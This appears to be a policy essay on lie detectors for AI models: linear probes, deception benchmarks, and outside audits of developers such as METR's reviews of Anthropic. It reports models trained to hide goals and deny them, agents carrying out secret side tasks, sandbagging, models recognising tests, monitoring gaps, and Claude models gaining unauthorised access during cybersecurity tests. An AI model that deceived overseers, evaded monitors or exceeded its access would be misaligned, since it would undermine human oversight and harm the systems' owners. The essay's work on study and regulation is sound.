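Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tried this on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). In one test, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and it can lie or confess. According to Cooney and colleagues, the paper reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false positive rate of 1%.

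Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute could reproduce the result only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The threshold should have been the level that 1% of ordinary answers exceeded, but the code used the level that 1% of all the tokens in those answers exceeded. When they corrected this, the share of deceptive answers caught in a set of roleplaying scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%, so the original threshold must have flagged more than 1% of ordinary answers.

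A probe that catches nearly three-quarters of lies could still be useful. But its performance changed this much even though the probe stayed the same, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had already warned that the choice of threshold was unstable. Anyone who relies on a published detection rate needs to know exactly how the researchers set the threshold.

### Lies that the early detectors missed

*Liars' Bench*, a collection of test cases by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025), covers a wider range of lies. Some of its models lie because of their instructions, and others because researchers trained them to. One kind of model assumes that the user is a man or a woman but denies it when asked. Another does badly on quiz questions if the prompt contains certain phrases. According to a summary by Cooney and colleagues, both probes and an older method based on follow-up questions did little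 better than chance in many of the settings.

A probe that has learned only one of the ways a model represents deception may miss lies that the model represents mainly in another. In *Caught in the Act* (2025), Boxo, Yoo and colleagues trained linear probes to recognise deceptive arguments by Llama and Qwen models. The probes did no better than chance on the smallest models but were over 90% accurate on some larger ones trained to reason. They also repeatedly removed a direction in the models' internal activity that separated honest from deceptive arguments and searched for another. They found 20 such directions in one model and nearly 100 in two others.

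### Whether the test cases are really lies

A detector can also get poor results because the test is flawed. To measure how often a detector is right, researchers need answers that they know are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all at Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks such examples. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

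Some apparent deception may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have meant to fool its owner, or may have learned that whining opens the door. The owner could test this by looking sceptical and seeing whether the dog tries something else. Likewise, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

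Roleplay causes a different problem, because a model that treats a scene as fiction may not be deceiving anyone. In one scenario from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who must tell the president whether classified documents are safe after a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a novel. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

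A prompt can also change what a model believes. Once Gemini had been told that it was Qwen, a competing model from Alibaba, it was very hard to convince otherwise. Researchers who labelled its claims to be Qwen as lies might be training a detector on sincere mistakes.

Labels can also be wrong because the test's answer key contains errors. Cooney and colleagues used an AI model to check a part of *Liars' Bench* in which models under pressure answer questions about dangerous knowledge. The checker disagreed with the official correct answer in 34% of the cases labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The checker may have made mistakes too, but some of the "lies" were probably correct answers, and even a perfect detector would score poorly on a test with such errors.

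Smith and colleagues considered several ways around these problems, such as detecting known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent, or using the model's written reasoning to establish what it believes. They think these approaches are valuable but insufficient, because researchers still have to work out what a model believes, and some future models may deceive without writing anything revealing. The two most informative studies of 2026 each used some of these approaches.

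### Models trained to deny what they know

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to behave in a particular way and deny it. One of them treats every user as a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine "allée", but when asked directly, it answers that it has no information about the user's gender. Its written reasoning contradicts this answer, and the researchers kept only test cases with this kind of contradiction. They found that the belief also affected tasks outside the training in 78% of cases for the better of the two base models they used for the gender experiment.

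The scores here are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. The simple probe scored 0.85 on models that had only been told to lie and 0.52 on the trained models. A newer probe, which reads the activity while the model answers "Did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, but the comparison favored the judge because the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues concluded that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. They thought detectors might still be useful as one of several auditing tools.

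The simple probe failed partly because of its threshold. Given a random lie and a random honest answer, it still scored the lie higher about 75% of the time. A different threshold would have worked better, but finding it would have required examples of these particular models lying, which a developer doesn't have when it suspects its model of an unknown deception.

### More data and larger probes

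In October, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI got much better results in *Telling FIBS*. They assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing a statement that the model had reason to consider false. Usually, the statement contradicted something earlier in the conversation or concerned a well-known fact. They also built larger probes that combine activity from six layers and many tokens.

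In the main test, an AI agent received an ordinary task along with secret instructions to do something the user hadn't asked for. After each step, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They supplied the answers "Yes" and "No" and compared the probe's scores for the two. Given one step from the secret task and one innocent step, the best probe ranked the secret one as more suspicious 98.7% of the time. The best AI monitor that read only the agent's actions did so 97.7% of the time.

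The difference was larger at a false positive rate of 1%. On the largest Qwen model tested, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps in the secret job than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a powerful Chinese model. A probe also costs far less to run, because no second large model has to read everything the first one does, and this removes a common excuse for not monitoring.

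These are the strongest results so far for catching agents while they are deceiving, but they have limits. The competing monitors couldn't see the agent's written reasoning, which often contains the best evidence. The researchers chose each 1% threshold using the test data, so a company can't assume the same rate in its own product. In one set of longer tasks, the general question produced too many false alarms, so the researchers had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task". A company may not know what to ask about. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false positives could be a problem in realistic use.

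They also tested eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. For five of the eight, a probe ranked a false denial above an honest one between 90.4% and 99.7% of the time. The median over all eight was 90.8%, compared with about 75% for the best probes in the earlier study, although the two tests weren't identical. But a much simpler method did just as well. Asking the model whether it had been truthful, then comparing the probabilities of the two possible answers, gave a median of 91.3%. For this kind of lie, reading the model's internal activity may add little.

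One of the eight models shows how a probe can work correctly and still miss a danger. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. It behaved normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of the model's denials to business customers, at a false positive rate of 2%, but only 2% of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it is in its free-user role. An auditor who spoke to it only as a free user would probably have cleared it.

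The dataset also covers only false statements, so these probes didn't learn to find omissions or misleading truths.

### Anthropic's use of such tools

Developers have a growing reason to examine their models' internal activity, because monitors that only read text will miss more if models write down less of the reasoning that matters. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a statement from Anthropic on 3 December, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

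Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to explain fully how neural networks work, but now prioritises safety work that can produce results within 6 to 18 months. Some of its tools translate a model's internal activity into text that an investigator can read, whereas a linear probe gives only a score. These tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but Lindsey writes that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

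That is a sensible way to use an imperfect detector. A legislature should take the caution seriously because it comes from a company with full access to its own models. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

### One million answers

If deception is rare, even a very good probe will flag more honest answers than deceptive ones. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers, 1,000 of them deceptive, and the probe catches 95% of the deceptive answers with a false positive rate of 1%. It will flag 950 deceptive answers and 9,990 honest ones.

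| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Honest answers | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All answers | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 9% of the flagged answers are deceptive. The probe rarely flags an honest answer, but honest answers outnumber deceptive ones 999 to 1. Watermark detectors lead to wrong accusations for the same reason when few of the texts they check are watermarked.

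The probe would still be useful for choosing what to review. Reading all 10,940 flagged answers would turn up 950 deceptive ones, compared with about 11 in a random sample of the same size. But if an authority fined the company for each flag, more than nine in ten of the fines would be wrong.

If a second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm the flags on about 903 deceptive answers and only 100 honest ones, so 90% of the remaining flags would be right. But two probes that read the same activity will probably make many of the same mistakes, so it is better to have a person check the answer against the logs.

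Basing a fine on the total number of flags is also risky. If the false positive rate were 1.1% instead of 1%, the probe would flag another 999 honest answers, about as many as there were deceptive answers. A company could look twice as deceptive as its competitor just because its users write a lot of fiction.

### What a regulator would need

A regulator can't use one probe on every company's models, because a probe's weights fit a particular network. Cooney and colleagues trained a new probe for each model, including separate ones for models derived from the same base. The same simple method's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 across the models they tested. The regulator would therefore need access to each model's internals, or a trusted way to have the company run the test.

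Outside researchers mostly study freely downloadable models because they can read those models' internal activity themselves. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed independent evaluators with access to internal systems comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. That access could let them test probes on Anthropic's commercial models, but the plan is voluntary, and a regulator would need the same access at companies that would rather not give it.

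Regulators and companies would also have to agree on test sets, with many kinds of lies and plenty of honest answers that look suspicious, such as fiction and sincere mistakes. For 95% of flags to be right in the example above, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.005%, one honest answer in 20,000. To be reasonably confident of a rate that low, testers would need about 60,000 honest answers with no false alarms. The labels would also have to be extremely accurate. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels in their carefully filtered dataset are wrong, about 150 times the false positive rate the testers would be trying to confirm.

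Someone other than the seller should publish the error rates, as the case of Workado's "98 percent" accurate detector showed. The rates should apply to the threshold and model version in use, and should be given separately for each kind of lie, because an average could hide a complete failure on the kind that matters most.

A company accused on the basis of a probe should also be able to see the flagged answer, repeat the measurement, and contest the result by arguing that the statement was true, fictional or an honest error. A linear probe's score comes with no explanation, so the argument would have to rely on other evidence, such as logs, instructions to the model and experiments that vary the circumstances. If that evidence is good enough to support a fine, the authority may not need to cite the probe.

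Companies could also train their models to score low on an official probe, just as they could train them to pass an official behavioural test. A regulator could keep its probe secret and forbid developers to use it in training. Cooney and colleagues didn't train any models to evade their detectors, but they consider doing so an important next step.

Probes could already help a developer meet a more modest duty to look for incidents, like the one LawAI proposed for California, because nobody would have to treat a flag as proof. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend probes for any potentially risky deployment, such as one involving a model with strong hacking skills.

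### Research that needs deceptive models

To develop these detectors, researchers need models that deceive, and they often have to make such models themselves. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* argues that this work lacks common standards. Because the EU's ban exempts research, each laboratory decides for itself what precautions to take.

The proposed remedy borrows from biology laboratories, which follow stricter rules for more dangerous organisms whatever the scientist's intentions. Research on deceptive AI would fall into one of four levels, based on how severe, widespread and reversible the possible harm is, whether it would affect vulnerable people, and how many ethical principles misuse could violate. The worst rating on any of these criteria would set the level. At the top two levels, researchers would have to develop ways to detect and reduce the deception alongside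 the deceptive system. At the highest level, they would also have to notify a regulator, undergo an outside security audit and accept limits on publication.

This seems reasonable for a system that builds false trust with strangers to get their bank details. It would be excessive for a model that knows a user's gender and denies it, but such a model would probably be assigned a low level. Models trained to evade lie detectors are a harder case, because the proposal puts mechanisms designed to avoid detection at the highest level, and Cooney and colleagues think researchers need to build these models next. Limits on publication would make it harder for others to check the results or agree on shared test sets. A regulator that wanted both safe research and trustworthy probes would need a way to give qualified outsiders access to these models without releasing them publicly.

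## Outside checks on what developers say about their models

Most of what the public knows about deceptive models comes from the companies that make them, and those companies may be mistaken or dishonest about them. Park and colleagues compared AI systems that behave well only during tests to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which polluted much less in laboratory tests than on the road. Outsiders discovered the difference, and Volkswagen then had to pay heavily under US law.

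### How three test cars exposed Volkswagen

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* that software in some Volkswagen cars detected emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, at up to 40 times the legal limit. The EPA tested only a few dozen vehicles a year. Neither those tests nor the carmakers' own checks on cars already in use had indicated a problem.

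The discovery was partly luck. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental organisation, commissioned West Virginia University's emissions centre, CAFEE, to test diesel cars sold in the United States, hoping to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible. A timeline from CAFEE (2019) shows that the engineers tested three cars in the spring of 2013, in the laboratory and on the road. One Volkswagen exceeded the limit on the road by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

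The ICCT gave the results to the EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) in May 2014. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that December, but its engineers didn't admit to CARB that they had used a "defeat device" until 3 September 2015. By then the regulators had put strong pressure on the company by refusing to approve its 2016 diesels until it accounted for the emissions. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains that every car sold in the United States needs an EPA certificate, and that a car with a defeat device can't have one.

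In January 2017 the US Justice Department announced that Volkswagen would plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in penalties, including a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. That is about $8,600 for each of the roughly 500,000 affected cars in the United States. A separate 2016 settlement, mostly to buy back or fix cars and compensate their owners, was worth up to $14.7 billion.

A rule is effective only if tests can detect violations. Volkswagen's cars kept passing official emissions tests even though their nitrogen oxide emissions on the road exceeded the legal limit. But the law was necessary too, because if defeat devices had been legal, the road tests that revealed the excess emissions would have done little more than embarrass the company.

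Volkswagen's engineers wrote the defeat software on purpose, so there were people at the company who knew about it and could admit to it. An AI model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, and its developer may be as unaware of this as the regulator. Deception is also harder for outsiders to detect in AI, because anyone can borrow a car and measure its exhaust on the road, but no comparable instrument exists for deception. The nearest equivalent to a road test is to compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary use, and the developer holds those records.

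### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on aims of their own. The company rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the 186-page document.

Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they probably couldn't do much serious harm unnoticed. It also considers it very unlikely that it has missed severe misalignment that affects their behaviour in general. If a model misbehaves in particular circumstances, Anthropic relies on monitoring and other safeguards to limit the harm. It is less confident about those safeguards if a model is misaligned in general, and says only that they are "somewhat likely" to work. One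 limitation it lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR had also helped investigate OpenAI's agents. The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they checked the company's argument and not its models. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions at its request.

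Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because they found the safeguards or the alignment training convincing. A model's hidden aims matter less if it can't yet do much damage in secret, but each more capable model needs a new argument that the risk is low.

The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This second doubt greatly affects how much a good result is worth as evidence. Suppose a reviewer initially puts the chance that a model has a dangerous hidden aim at 5%, and expects a model without one to pass the developer's assessment 99% of the time.

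| Chance that a model with a hidden aim passes | Reviewer's estimate after a pass |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 4.1% |
| 50% | about 2.6% |
| 10% | about 0.5% |

If the assessment misses most hidden aims, the reviewer should be almost as worried after the pass as before it. Nobody knows which row describes today's assessments. To find out, researchers would need models whose hidden aims they already know, and those aims would have to resemble the unknown ones. The same requirement limits work on lie detectors.

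### What the public version left out

Anthropic's internal report contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since a list of what a monitor misses would help anyone trying to get past it, possibly including a later model trained on the list. But readers learned that the monitoring was weaker than it looked only because Anthropic let METR publish the criticism, and another company might not have.

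METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators saw extensive internal data and had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the redactions mattered. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Without that evidence, outsiders couldn't check METR's reasoning, though METR could publish its conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing.

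In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's statement on this subject. In the public report from August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.5 and would have had no way to check.

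Outside scrutiny can also help a company learn about its own models. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material to share with METR. METR had not yet read any of this set, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

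Anthropic isn't the only company whose safeguards look weaker from inside, as METR also found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026.

### What the law requires developers to say and show

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe its approach to outside assessment in its published safety framework. Before releasing a new frontier model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators.

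Because California can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, the company has a reason to promise less. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, accuses it of doing this by supplementing its main safety policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that contains nothing binding about internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended this as necessary for flexibility, which is a reasonable concern when the science changes every few months. But California can't easily enforce a standard that the company keeps flexible, and a stricter voluntary policy is worth less if the company can drop it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

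SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their frameworks. It doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

This rule works well against a company that lies. If a developer announces that it monitors all its internal agents but has switched the monitor off for half of them, an investigator could prove the lie from ordinary records. But if a model has been sandbagging and the developer sincerely reports that the model lacks dangerous abilities, the public is just as misinformed and the developer has a good defence. Whether its belief was reasonable depends partly on which tests existed at the time.

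Selective statements fall in between. If anyone challenged Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" under this rule, the company could point to its own central estimate and would probably win.

The EU goes further on outside testing. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in 2025 and separate from the code on marking AI content, has a safety and security chapter for the most capable models. Companies following the chapter must assess four risks, including loss of control. They must try to prevent models from deceiving evaluators, for example by sandbagging. They must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed or they searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. Companies also send the AI Office a report on each model before release.

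The AI Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs the voluntary Code, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers resemble the EPA's over Volkswagen, except that the EPA could keep a car off the market by refusing a certificate, while the AI Office can act only after a model reaches the market.

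The White House commitment of September 2026, by contrast, has no enforcement mechanism. A company that breaks it may get bad publicity, but no agency can fine it for the breach alone. If the company told customers it was keeping the commitment when it wasn't, however, the FTC could treat that as a deceptive claim, as it would any other false statement about a product.

### Trust but verify

SB 53 follows the "trust but verify" approach from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a study that preceded the law. In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting the approach into practice. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies then check whether the companies'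 claims are true and whether the practices work.

Singer and colleagues see this as a way out of a dilemma. Legislating too early may fix a bad policy in place, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. A law that produces evidence lets the legislature act now and write more specific rules later. Singer and colleagues think California still needs more capacity to evaluate models and has to receive enough information about serious incidents.

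Commentators have questioned whether developers' claims can be verified. Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* notes that the 2025 report recommended verification and also documented AI systems that engaged in "strategic deception" and tried to deactivate oversight. Outside checks add little if the systems can deceive the inspectors.

The objection is partly right, but a deceptive model interferes with only some of the jobs that make up verification. The table compares who did each job in the Volkswagen case with who does it now for models that may deceive their developers. The last column is a suggestion that builds on Carnegie's division between companies and government.

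| Job | Volkswagen | Deceptive models today | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the forbidden behaviour | Congress and the EPA | Mostly each developer, in its own framework | Legislators and regulators |
| Build the test | The EPA, then university engineers | Developers and a few research groups | Independent researchers, with developers' help |
| Run the test | Volkswagen and the EPA, then the university | Developers and evaluators they invite | Developers routinely, and outsiders they can't dismiss |
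| See the results | Regulators and the public | Whoever the developer chooses, except where the law gives a regulator access | The regulator in full, and the public as far as is safe |
| Act on them | The EPA, CARB and the courts | The developer, the AI Office and, within limits, California | A regulator that can delay or stop a release |

A model that recognises tests interferes with the second and third jobs, building tests and running them. It doesn't prevent a legislature from defining what is forbidden, or a regulator from seeing the same results as the company. Those are political decisions that governments could make before anyone invents a better test.

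Developers should still do much of the testing. They know their models best, can test them throughout training and can fix what they find. But if the same company also chooses the standard, decides who sees the results and judges whether they are good enough, a release worth $50 million to it would depend on the judgment of people who want the release to go ahead. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation wouldn't change their incentive much, even if the state were certain to detect a violation.

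### Whether there is anything to verify yet

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators who examined OpenAI's agents, thinks talk of auditing is premature. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of their models are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to cleanly verify or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training just taught the models to do well on the tests.

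She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists by forming hypotheses about a risk, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, and researchers with no stake in faster progress could join the debate about standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, since a verdict alone doesn't show whether an investigation was careful or just friendly to the developer.

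Claims about a model's hidden aims don't seem ready for an audit. Auditors can check a company's accounts because accountants agree on what counts as revenue, but there is no agreed measure of a model's tendency to scheme. Many more ordinary claims can be audited now. An outsider can check whether a company monitors the agents it says it monitors, keeps its logs where agents can't alter them, or ran the tests it reported. These checks would expose a company that skipped its tests, though they wouldn't detect a model that passes every test by deception.

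### Evaluators who depend on the company

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing, "employee-like" access, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He compared this to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it isn't. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

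METR's willingness to disagree with Anthropic partly answers the charge about independence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and found that the report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

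The point about authority is much harder to answer. A bank can't dismiss a government supervisor for writing an unwelcome report, but Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR. An evaluator that knows this may soften its wording without noticing. A legislature could solve most of the problem by having the regulator choose the evaluator, funding the work through a levy on all developers, and giving the evaluator a fixed term and the right to publish without the company's approval. Friendships between evaluators and developers' staff would be harder to regulate, because many experts in the field know each other.

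The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. For instance, a company could defend itself in court with a certificate from an undemanding auditor.

### Secrets

Companies object that outsiders could leak trade secrets or security weaknesses, and they are right to worry. But a company can keep such information from the public and still let outside reviewers check what it withholds. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers read the full and redacted drafts and judged the redactions justified on balance. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), they again saw the full version, including five passages missing from the public one, and assessed whether Anthropic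 had good reasons to remove them.

A regulator could make this standard practice. SB 53 already lets companies redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted versions for five years. An independent reader could compare the two versions and say whether the public one is misleading. METR did this informally when it wrote that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked.

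The method is limited when the main evidence is secret, as it was in the assessment of Anthropic's research speed. The public then has to trust the evaluator, so the evaluator's independence matters even more.

### Too few people who can do it

There are few qualified evaluators, and the EU makes an exception for companies that can't find one, so a shortage could weaken the rule just as the number of models is growing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, so training more people won't be enough.

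The Carnegie guide shows how small the field is. By the time it came out, one of its writers had joined Anthropic, one of its advisers had joined OpenAI, and another writer had joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the state's incident reports. Governments badly need such people but compete for them with companies that can usually pay far more.

However, a regulator doesn't have to find every problem itself. The EPA had engineers and a laboratory, and it still missed what the university found with three cars. The EPA's and CARB's expertise mattered most after that discovery. CARB retested the cars after the recall, found that emissions were still too high, and kept asking questions until Volkswagen ran out of technical explanations. An agency that couldn't repeat the measurements might have accepted the recall and ended its investigation.
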